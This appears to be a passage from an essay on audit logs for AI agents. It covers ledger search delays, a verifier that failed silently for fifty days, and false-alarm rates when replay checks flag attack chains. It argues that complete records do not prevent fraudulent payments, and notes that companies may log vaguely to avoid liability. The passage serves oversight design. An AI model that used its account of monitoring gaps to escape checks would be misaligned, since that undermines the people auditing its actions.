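Searching can become slow before storage becomes expensive. In Jing's ledger, finding the oldest of 50,000 entries took 676 milliseconds at first and 228 after an improvement. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day reaches that size in a month or two. If the harness searches the ledger before each action, as Jing's does, the delay slows the agent as well as the auditor. The usual remedy is an index.

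### Logs that nobody reads

Companies already have many logs that nobody reads. Some of the 2026 incidents sat in such transcripts for months. Automatic checking does not solve this unless someone confirms that the checker works. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their own verifiers verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready, because it treated the absence of errors as a sign of health. A safer test is to add a deliberately broken record now and then and confirm that the verifier raises an alarm.

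Better records can make automatic checks more practical. In the replay study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, general rules caught most chains of attack but flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, because the logs lacked approvals and times. In Shah and Kathrotia's own test, a standard tracing format led to false alarms in 35 percent of harmless runs, while their fuller records led to none in 120. Real work would surely produce some false alarms, but the comparison suggests that a few extra fields could save reviewers a lot of time.

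A record can also be useful even if nobody reads it regularly. If the supplier complains, the company only needs to find one payment. But a leak that nobody notices gives the company no reason to search its records, so continuous checks are more important for access to private data than for payments.

### Satisfying an auditor without preventing harm

The record of the fraudulent payment could have every field complete and every hash matching. An auditor who checks only for complete records would pass the company, although it has lost 4,800 dollars and will lose more if the fraudster writes again.

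Nian and colleagues reply that companies do not have to choose between prevention and records, since the same code can check an action, block it if necessary and record the decision. Aegis does this. But their reply applies only to what the code can check. A company can install such a program and keep excellent records but still have no rule about changed bank accounts.

The record helps with prevention mainly by making that omission visible. After one loss, the company can find the missing rule instead of guessing whether the model, the filter or the clerk was at fault. The auditor can also ask how many payments went to changed accounts without a telephone call, which is a better question than whether the log is complete. With the fields in the table, ordinary code could pick out the payments to changed accounts that nobody had approved, and the company could check those with its suppliers.

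The same visibility gives the company a reason to keep poor records. A full log of the fraud would give the supplier strong evidence that the company had paid a new account without any check, which the company could more easily dispute if the log were vague. Companies that choose which fields to log may therefore leave out the most revealing ones. A bank could counter this by accepting payments from agents only if companies keep a minimum record. It could do so before the EU's rules apply and for agents that those rules will never cover.
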